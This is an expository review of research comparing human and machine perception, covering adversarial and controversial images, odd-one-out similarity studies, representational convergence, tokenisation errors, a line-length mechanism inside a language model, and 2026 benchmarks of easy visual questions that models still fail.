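Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made such pictures by searching through the output of an image generator. They took two robust networks at a time and looked for a picture that one would confidently label, for example, "lion" and the other "container ship". Researchers call these controversial stimuli. Four networks, eight categories and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. They contain object-like forms, some easy to recognise and others ambiguous.

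Sixty people then looked at the pictures for as long as they liked and chose between the two labels. Ten people judged each picture. The majority view of the other nine predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' labels matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their answer only about half the time.

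The informative part of this result is that no network stood out. The four networks had to average about 50%, because the two being compared always gave opposite labels, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. But their individual scores could have differed. If one network had divided lions from container ships where people do, it would have scored much higher and the others lower. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated people whose answers followed one network's probabilities, and that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

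The search also targeted the networks but not the people, which put the networks at a disadvantage. When the team tested each network only on pictures designed to make the other three disagree with each other, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

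I think the gap of 14 percentage points is better evidence of a general difference than the coin-toss result. It doesn't estimate the gap for everyday pictures, because the team chose these pictures for dividing robust networks. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures. More robust networks were no closer to people. Adversarial training controls what a network does on images very close to ordinary photographs, and these pictures were further away.

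This finding goes beyond the low error consistency between people and networks on blurred or noisy photographs, where people may be guessing if the picture is badly degraded. Here people often weren't guessing, and the networks that the search had targeted matched the answers people marked as certain only about half the time.

### People respond to some of the same changes

People aren't completely immune to adversarial examples. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes to pictures that fooled many networks, after adding a step that imitates early processing in the human eye and brain. When people saw the altered pictures only briefly, the changes influenced their answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*,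 also found that subtle changes computed for networks can sway people's judgments.

These results fit the idea that people can also detect some of the patterns networks use, but normally give them little weight. Influencing people's answers is still a much weaker effect than switching a network from a correct "elephant" to a confident "clock". But the researchers computed the changes for networks and then tried them on people. If someone could compute changes for a human brain in the same way, the effect on people might be much larger.

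Across eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people choosing from a list of labels pick the machine's label for an image more often than chance. One experiment used pictures from a method that can make a network label a daisy "jaguar" by altering only 2% of the pixels, near the border.

People may choose the same label as the machine without seeing a jaguar. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely from person to person and from picture to picture. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. If a picture is mostly yellow and black stripes, "school bus" is a sensible guess when the other choices are "penguin" and "teapot". Once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and answers,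 agreement dropped to nearly chance. The original experiments show that people can use clues in some of these pictures, but not that people and machines perceive them alike.

### How much more data helps

More training data might make networks less vulnerable. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in several ways, including changing colours, overlaying geometric patterns and applying artistic styles, and measured how often a network mislabelled a picture it had labelled correctly before the alteration. Each tenfold increase in training data reduced this failure rate by about 3.2 percentage points.

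At that rate, going from the smallest training set to one almost 20,000 times as large, the largest, would cut failures by only about 13 points. Most of that reduction may be due to network size, because larger networks usually get larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the two effects separately, ten times as much data cut failures by 0.46 points, while a network ten times as large cut them by 12.5. The effects are difficult to separate with just 36 networks that also differ in design and training, so I wouldn't rely on the exact split.

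The choice of training images also seems to matter. The network with the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, was a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Some networks trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. In a separate test with ten categories, six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest geometric patterns, while the best networks were about 87% accurate.

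Zimmerli and colleagues made their alterations with fixed recipes rather than using a network's own numbers to search for its weak points, so their figures don't show how much training data helps against inputs found by such a search. The evidence on those inputs is less encouraging. Metamers computed from networks with very large training sets were still unrecognisable to people, and CLIP, which also had an enormous training set, matched noise to "a photo of a bedroom".

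## What measurements inside the models show

Computed inputs reveal strange boundaries around a network's categories, but not how it arranges ordinary things, such as whether it puts a lizard closer to a dog or to a leaf. Researchers study this by comparing representations. A network's representation of a picture or word is the list of numbers that a layer produces in response to it. Nobody can read such a list out of a person's head, so researchers infer one from the person's judgements.

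### Picking the odd one out

A common method is to show three things and ask which is least like the other two. The third item sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives an example in which tomato and milk might go together if the third item is a table, because both are food, but milk might go with wine if wine replaces the table.

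The standard collection covers 1,854 objects, which can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. People have judged about 4.7 million of these. A statistical procedure then gives each object a weight of zero or more on several dozen dimensions, and adjusts the weights until they predict people's choices as well as possible:

similarity of A and B = sum over all dimensions of (A's weight × B's weight)

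chance that C is the odd one out = e^(similarity of A and B) ÷ [e^(similarity of A and B) + e^(similarity of A and C) + e^(similarity of B and C)]

If tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and neither has anything in common with a table, the chance that someone picks the table as the odd one out is e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%. The procedure doesn't label the dimensions. Researchers look at the objects with the highest weights on each dimension and name it, for example "food-related" or "red".

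In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the same 4.7 million questions to two models. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures of the objects, while ChatGPT-3.5 received their names with short definitions. The team kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 already found for people. These dimensions predicted 63.4% of Gemini's choices on new questions and 64.1% of people's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The similar percentages show that Gemini and people each chose in a regular way, but don't establish that they chose in the same way.

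The team compared each model's dimensions with the human ones. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 31 of ChatGPT's. That is a fairly low threshold, since a perfect match would be 1. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only people had them for red, white and black. The models used narrower categories, such as headwear and frozen treats, where people used broader ones. In one set of three objects, people apparently chose by the colour red and ChatGPT by whether the objects were protective.

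Part of the reason ChatGPT made little use of colour must be that the experiment gave it dictionary definitions of objects. A definition of a carrot will probably mention that it is a vegetable but may leave out that it is orange. When Du and colleagues described the actual photographs instead, language models' choices became more like people's. The definitions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for any particular colour.

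### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, ran a similar comparison with VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so the team calculated its choices by pairing the two pictures with the most similar lists of numbers and treating the third as the odd one out. From 20 million such choices, they got 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people.

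The two sets of similarities were moderately correlated (0.55), but the dimensions behind them were quite different. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while many of the network's concerned how things look or mixed the two. One of the network's dimensions seemed to be about animals, but cages and wire mesh scored high on it and some animals scored very low. Its dimension for string also included other thin, curvy things.

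The usual ways of inspecting a network had not revealed this. The team used an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, and the pictures fitted the names people had given it. The team found the cages only by looking for photographs on which the network and people disagreed.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions. Someone who only counted matching answers would have recorded these cases as agreement.

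These two studies don't support a simple rule about how machines differ from people. People relied on appearance more than ChatGPT did and less than VGG-16 did, roughly as we'd expect since ChatGPT learned from text and VGG-16 from labelled photographs. CLIP, which learned from both, relied on appearance less than VGG-16 but still more than people. The task may also exaggerate the difference, because someone asked to compare objects will probably think about what they are for, even if the early stages of their vision work much as the network does.

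A similarity score also depends on how researchers test the model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes three ways of mapping a language model's concepts: having it check lists of features, pick the odd one out, or rate pairs for similarity. The model's feature-list map accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in three human maps made with the same methods, while its pair-rating map accounted for only 14% to 51%. The human maps agreed with one another much better than the model's did. Researchers using just one method could have concluded that the model was very human-like or hardly human-like, depending on which they chose. The model is old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

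People and networks can also agree at only one stage of processing. Kamao and colleagues searched for human metamers and found that people and networks were more alike in high-level features than in early image processing.

### Lizards next to leaves

A network can group all its dogs correctly without representing dogs as more similar to fish than to chairs. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested this with odd-one-out questions at three levels, answered by 473 people. The questions used three broadly different things, three things of the same kind, or two things of one kind and one of another.

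Networks trained on category labels did well on the last type, matching people's majority answer about 82% to 94% of the time, while an individual person matched the majority of the others 89% of the time. When the things were broadly different, people matched one another 62% of the time. A vision transformer trained on labels matched people only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the best of the original networks reached 57%. This probably results from how the networks learn. A network trained to name photographs loses points for confusing a dog with a wolf, but gains nothing from placing both nearer to a fish than to a chair.

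The team then tried to teach networks the missing structure, in four steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, and adjusted its output to predict people's odd-one-out choices.
2. They used the adjusted network, the teacher, to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups, and repeatedly drew two photographs from one group and one from another.
3. For each set of three, the teacher calculated how likely a person would be to choose each photograph.
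4. They trained other networks to give similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

After retraining, all the networks scored between 66% and 69% on questions about broadly different things. These scores are higher than the agreement between people because the networks were compared with the majority answer, which evens out individual quirks. In the label-trained transformer, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and retraining moved them closer to other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad questions, its correlation with how long people hesitated rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

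The networks had been trained on the same kind of question that the test used, so their better scores on it are not surprising. The gains on other tasks are more persuasive. When a network had only one labelled example of each category to learn from, retraining helped in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on a set of natural photographs that networks often get wrong rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These designs could therefore learn the missing levels, and a modest number of human judgements supplied much of what ordinary training had left out.

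Learning from text doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored about the same as or slightly higher than the better original networks, but well below the retrained ones.

### What text teaches about the senses

A model trained only on text has never received a colour or a sound, but people have written a great deal about both. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, notes, consonants, tastes, instruments and loudness levels. The models received descriptions instead of the sensations, such as the six-character code used for a colour in web design. Each request also included three examples of human ratings.

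| | Highest correlation with people's judgements | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two groups of people had a correlation of only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The team collected both sets of human ratings themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

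The ratings also had some of the structure of human perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart, one at twice the frequency of the other, as especially alike. GPT-3's ratings fell as notes got further apart but jumped at one octave, so a map of the ratings forms a spiral. GPT-4's colour ratings formed the colour wheel. When the team asked in Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do.

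The descriptions helped these models a good deal. A frequency in hertz is already a measurement, and any book on music theory explains octaves. GPT-4 referred to the octave in 10 of the 13 explanations it gave for pairs with that ratio. Marjieh and colleagues set out to measure how much a system can work out about human senses from what people have written. Their experiment shows this, but it doesn't show that the system could recognise a trumpet.

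People also have second-hand knowledge of this kind. Those born blind, for example, can judge colours much as sighted people do. But such knowledge seems less complete for some parts of experience than for others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as pleasantness or size, six covered the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?"), and five covered movements of parts of the body. The team then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

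Sixteen of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales showed no evidence of a shortfall, compared with 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. One possible reason is that people seldom write down how they move, such as which muscles they use to climb stairs.

Xu and colleagues suspect that training on images helps bring models closer to people. GPT-4, whose training included images, was closer to people than the text-only GPT-3.5, and its advantage was largest on scales related to vision. How strongly a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, but for only 26% in a similar comparison of two Google models.

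Images can't be the only reason, though. GPT-4's taste ratings for words matched a person's almost as closely as another person's would, and pictures don't let a model taste anything. Marjieh and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved on earlier models by about as much for pitch as for colour, and that showing it the colours worked slightly worse than giving it their codes. GPT-4 had probably learned from better text as well as from images, and these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two.

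Later results are mixed. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), the larger GPT models' ratings mostly followed the human pattern, although GPT-4o overestimated how much people experience things through hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including leading ones, by having them list the properties of abstract concepts. People's lists draw heavily on the senses, feelings and social life, and the models' lists differed from them widely and consistently. Yet inside Google's Gemma models, the researchers found features related to the same kinds of experience. A model may therefore represent something about the senses that it doesn't use when it lists properties.

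### Whether better models become more alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text develop more similar representations as they get larger, even though they have no input in common. They propose that capable models are all approaching one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

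The evidence comes mainly from comparing neighbours. Take a thousand photographs with captions, and give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For a photograph of a harbour, find the ten photographs that the vision model places nearest to it. Then find the ten captions that the language model places nearest to the harbour's caption, and count how many belong to the same photographs:

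neighbour overlap = shared neighbours ÷ neighbours counted, averaged over all items

Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on this measure by chance. The best match Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, and they left open whether that is a lot. That score is far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differed between the two models.

Several groups have since tested whether the increase is real. Similarity scores can rise because larger models have more layers and more numbers per item, which creates more opportunities for chance matches. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this. After the correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth disappeared from a measure that uses all the distances. This suggested that larger models become more alike in which items they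 place close together, but not in the overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disagrees about the arrangement as a whole. It reports growing agreement among models on the spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. But when the test required models to agree on the distances themselves, convergence weakened for both near and far items.

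A third paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), argues that much of the dispute comes from the measures. The spanning tree gives mostly the same information as each item's single nearest neighbour. The correction for size can remove growth in the overall measure because of how it handles the best-matching layers, so overall convergence is still an open question.

The paper also examines why neighbour overlap drops sharply in larger collections. The ten photographs nearest to one of a golden retriever may show assorted dogs in a collection of a thousand, but in a collection of a million they will all show golden retrievers, and two models must pick out the same ones to score well. A low score on the larger collection therefore results at least partly from a harder test.

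The growth in neighbour overlap has held up best. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges no consensus on what the models are converging towards. It could be the structure of the world, or the habits of the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. Two models can also become more like each other without becoming equally like us, as the example of the lizards among the leaves suggests.

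### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, many people noticed that leading chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry". This seemed absurd for systems that could write working software, but those systems receive tokens and not letters. One version of OpenAI's software, for example, cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" when no space comes before it, and the model receives only a number for each piece. The r's are distributed among the pieces like this:

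1 in "str" + 0 in "aw" + 2 in "berry" = 3

A person can count the letters by looking at the word, but the model can't, because the number it receives for "berry" doesn't show that there are two r's. To count them, it has to combine the spelling of "berry", learned from other text such as spelling lists and discussions of typing errors, with what it has learned about the word's other pieces.

The error comes mostly from how the models receive text, as tokens, and doesn't show that they couldn't count to three. Tokens were probably not the only cause, since some models could spell the word correctly and still miscount. But if a model first writes the word out one letter at a time, each letter usually becomes a separate token, and the model only has to count items in a list. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can do this without being told to. OpenAI's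 o1, released in September 2024, was an early example.

Leading models now get the strawberry question right, but it has become a poor test because the web is full of discussions of it, and a model could have learned the answer from them. A better test would use an unfamiliar word and not let the model spell it out first.

### How a model finds the end of a line

Language models are also surprisingly good at predicting where a line of text will break, even though this depends on letters they don't receive. Much of the text they learn from, such as old emails and computer code, has a maximum line length. To predict a break, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, how many are allowed, and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, does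 this.

The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly, whatever the width. In the example they studied most closely, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight were left, so the model had to start a new line.

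The model first estimates the length of the line so far using attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several heads make rough estimates from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct them if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The sum of these estimates is more accurate than any one of them, but a count read from the model's early layers is still typically off by about five characters.

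The model stores the character count using ten internal features, rather than a single number that gets bigger. The features respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the line of text gets longer. Together they trace a twisting curve, with each position on the curve standing for a length. The curve fits almost entirely into six directions. Giving each of 150 lengths its own direction would take 150, and a straight line would have to be very long to keep the lengths clearly apart.

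Other attention heads measure the remaining space by rotating the curve for the current line length to line up with a similar curve for the maximum width. The match is strongest when the line is just short of the limit. One such head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets does. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

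To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal count with the average count for a different length and left the text unchanged. This changed whether the model started a new line. When they deleted the six directions that hold the count, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. These results are stronger evidence than a similarity score because they show that the model uses the count.

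Some brain cells in mice work similarly, responding to particular places or at particular distances from a wall. The wider ranges for longer lines also resemble the way animals represent larger numbers less precisely. But Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that the model does consistently well, partly because they expected its mechanism to be easier to find, so we can't assume that the rest of the model is as orderly. Other models vary in this skill, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how good they are at it.

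A model can track 42 characters across a line yet miscount the r's in a word that has three, probably because it has had more practice with line length. Every wrapped document gives it repeated feedback on line length, whereas very little text requires counting the r's in a word.

The researchers used these findings to build an illusion for the model. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to restart a count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@". When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example, where it meant nothing, and kept the line the same length, those heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. It also misidentified the shorter of two pieces of text.

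Most of the 180 character pairs that Gurnee and colleagues tried had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the model's top prediction. The few that had a large effect, such as ">>" and "||", mostly looked like code. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks to people, possibly because we have learned to treat such angles as signs of depth. In both illusions, a normally useful cue may distort a judgement of length where it doesn't apply, though Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the two work in the same way. The arrowheads wouldn't affect a model that receives only tokens, just as "@@" wouldn't make a person misjudge a line.

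## Easy questions that the strongest models still get wrong

Gurnee and colleagues had to study a model's internals to find the "@@" illusion. Ordinary users find other mistakes by accident and post them online, often because the same system has just done something much harder. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected such posts in *Humanity's First Exam* and used them to plan a test of whether leading models can answer easy questions every time.

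### Right once and right every time

The Google team sorted the errors into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or obeying a rule about the format of an answer, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and it had to be shocking for a leading model to get it wrong. A model also had to have already answered it incorrectly. In May and June 2026, five models each answered every candidate question four times, and the team kept only questions with at least one wrong answer among the 20.

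One question is to name, in order, the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The answer given in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. The letters are part of a picture, so tokens can't explain a mistake, as they could when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Another question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

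The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Eighteen models took the test without web search or the ability to run code.

The strict score measures the reliability floor, or how often a model is right every time over repeated tries and close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models tried each question six times, so the score is presumably an estimate of how often four tries drawn from the six would all be right. If so, one wrong answer among the six cuts a question's estimated chance of passing to a third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of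 four leave it out.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a strict score of 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models had 18.6%.

A drop from 97% to 86% may look worrying, but some drop is unavoidable when a test requires many correct answers. If errors occur independently, then

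chance that every answer is right = (chance that one answer is right)^(number of answers)

If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all four answers right 89% of the time and all 16 right 61% of the time. The top models got all 16 right much more often than that, so their errors must be clustered. An accuracy of 97% means an average of 0.48 wrong answers per set of 16. If 14.2% of the sets contain a mistake, those sets must average about 3.4 mistakes each (0.48 ÷ 0.142), compared with about 1.2 if errors were independent. If a model got every answer right in some sets and every answer wrong in the rest, its strict score (the share of sets with no mistakes) would equal its single-try score of 97%. The actual strict score is about two thirds of the way from 61% to 97%.

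Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates add up. If the model is 97% accurate at each step and its errors are independent, a chain of 23 steps will fail more often than not. If errors instead cluster in certain kinds of steps, the model could complete a much longer chain that avoids those steps, but could fail a short chain that includes even one.

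People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried each original question, and the team kept it if at least three answered correctly. According to Faisal, people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. If that average refers to the original questions, more than a third of them had one wrong answer among the four. A single attempt doesn't show how consistently people would answer correctly. If their errors were scattered at random, a 90.8% average would give them a strict score of 21%, but people's errors probably cluster too, and some may have been careless.

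Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas lists the two largest kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors were common partly because 58% of the test's questions come with a picture, but the models were also at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had a picture. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

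Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were used to select the kinds of question that models tend to fail. This makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. The effect is smaller for the newest models, because the five used for selection were older than the leaders in the final results. The selection therefore did not target the particular mistakes of GPT-6.2 Astra.

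### Questions that people pass and models fail

Models score much lower when questions are selected more strictly. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,876 short questions about pictures, on tasks such as counting, following a line through crossings and reading text. Three people, working independently, all had to answer each question correctly. The team removed questions that a model could answer without the picture, and then those that models had already mastered.

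GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, the highest of eight models, although a model got credit for a question if any of its three tries was right. It correctly answered 90% of questions about recognising shapes and 84% of those about tracing lines, but only 27.5% of those about counting, which was still the highest counting score of the eight.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong in ordinary use, because the collection keeps only questions that people got right and models struggled with. Suppose a model gets 98% of 10,000 everyday questions right. On a test made up of the 200 it failed, it would score zero. The filter for people raises their scores. If three people each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, all three will be right 73% of the time, and the other 27% of questions are left out. This selection guarantees a large gap between people and models.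 Su and colleagues warn against treating the scores as everyday error rates. The collection is more useful for comparing one kind of task with another.

Even that comparison needs some care, because an easy question can still be tedious. In one counting question, the task is to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. The people who checked the questions could zoom in on the original picture, while software resized the pictures for some of the models. A person who enlarges the picture and works across it row by row has an advantage that isn't purely perceptual. GPT-6 Astra received its pictures at full size, so resizing can't explain its low score on counting.

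### What a scene implies

People see at a glance whether a car will fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped chasing a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 tasks like these, 288 with pictures and 234 with videos. The models and a group of twenty people all had to answer in their own words. The people got 93.1% right, and the best model, again GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

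This gap is larger than the one in Humanity's First Exam, and it is hard to explain as the result of picking questions that models get wrong. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review removed 85% of them, mainly because people could disagree about the answer or because the task required only sharp eyesight. Requiring reviewers to agree will have raised people's score, but it didn't single out questions that models get wrong. The tasks also depended on the pictures and videos, since GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without them.

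Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. In 53% of them, the model got something visible wrong, such as the size of a gap or the direction a person was facing. The most common mistakes of this kind were missing the decisive detail (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Another 41% of failures involved something the viewer had to infer, such as a motive or an object hidden behind another. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%. The large share of visual mistakes is surprising because the tasks were meant to test inference, and reviewers had thrown out any that a close-up of the right part of the picture would settle.

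We can't always tell what caused a wrong answer. A model may have detected that a man was facing away but not treated it as important, which would look the same as not having seen it. I would therefore treat the split between the 53% and the 41% as rough, but the 5% for logic is so low that logic errors would still be a small share even if a moderate number of cases were misclassified.

The gap is also closing quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. In OpenAI's Sol series, scores rose from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 to 46.6% for GPT-6.1. These results don't include the newest models of November 2026. Tools that let a model manipulate the picture while it works also helped but did not close the gap.

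### Distances on a tabletop

Machines aren't behind on every visual task that people find natural. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a picture, described how one object would move, and asked what the scene would be like afterwards. For example, they might ask which of two other objects a cup would be closer to if it moved ten centimetres to the left. On the pictures that came from recordings of robots working on tabletops, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.9% of the time and people 77.2%.

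| Question about the scene after the move | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Which three objects are closest? | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| How many objects are nearby? | 63.5% | 82.3% |
| Is it to the left or the right? | 86.7% | 95.0% |
| Is it near another object? | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| Is something hidden from view? | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Which object is nearer the camera? | 70.4% | 83.3% |

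The model was ahead in all seven categories, including one that involves counting. People gave only 403 answers in total, so their average could be off by about four percentage points, much less than the difference of nearly 13 points. Claude Fable 5.1 did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra.

The scoring may have favoured the machines slightly. Nobody had measured where the objects on the real tables were, so the team used software that estimates depth from pictures. If a model misjudges depth the same way the software does, it gets credit for the error. The team tried to prevent this by leaving out borderline cases and checking the test questions by hand. People may also have had trouble with instructions in centimetres, because they don't usually think about distance in numbers when they move a cup.

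A second set of pictures came from simulated homes, where the simulation provided the exact position of every object. People were right 64.2% of the time on this set and GPT-6 Astra 60.2%, but with only 120 human answers, that difference could easily be chance. The model clearly beat people only on the first set, where the right answers are themselves estimates, though the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the size of the scene.

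FlowBench is still a useful check on the other tests. A program generated its questions from the positions of the objects, and nobody selected them based on whether people got them right or models got them wrong. Without that selection, the best models and people have much closer scores, and the models can score higher.

### Why a model misses what is in the picture

One explanation for the failures is that models answer from what they expect rather than from what the picture shows. An Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with altered versions of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly in the ordinary versions, but across seven kinds of altered picture they were right only about 17% of the time. They mostly gave the number that was correct for the ordinary version. Telling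 them to rely only on the picture improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Those models date from early 2025, but some newer ones still make this kind of mistake. One picture in HumanSightBench shows a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models each read it three times, and all 12 answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout", which a jagged bubble in a comic might well contain. People also read what they expect, which is why they find it hard to spot typos in their own writing. But they can usually stop doing this when asked to copy the letters or to count the legs of a dog in front of them.

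Su and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. Other examples need a different explanation. The four models also failed to recognise a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, calling it a cat, a tiger or a fox, though nothing in the scene would make someone expect a cat. The models seem to have relied on local clues, such as the shape of an ear, without piecing together the whole outline, much like the networks that failed Doshi's test with rearranged pieces.

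A second explanation is that the model receives the visual information but doesn't use it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Stephanie Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers taken directly from the picture encoder's numerical output with answers the complete vision-language model gave when asked in words. On tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two pictures, the complete models did far worse than their own encoders, and sometimes little better than guessing. The visual information was still present in later parts of the model, so the main problem was that the language model failed to use it.

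The comparison favors the encoder somewhat, because researchers decide for each task how to turn its numbers into an answer, whereas the complete model has to infer the task from a sentence. But the finding fits well with Vo's results. If a language model makes little use of the picture, its answer will depend more on what it learned from text, where dogs nearly always have four legs.

We can also separate seeing from reasoning by replacing the picture with a good description of it. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Perception*, testing five models on physics and geometry problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the strongest of the five. On one set of school geometry problems, average accuracy rose from 46.9% with the diagram to 73.2% with a description written by a person. So misreading the diagram must have caused many of the failures, unless the descriptions gave away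 part of the solution by pointing out what mattered.

In physics, the main source of errors depended on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a problem with the diagram, a human description helped it solve the problem 61% of the time. A description helped Meta's LLaMA-4 Maverick only 7% of the time, so its main difficulty was probably the physics. Diagrams could also do harm. On one physics test, a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL solved some problems from the text alone, but failed 46% of those when the diagram was added. Some of those failures would probably have happened anyway, since a model doesn't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The diagrams helped with other problems, and average accuracy rose slightly.

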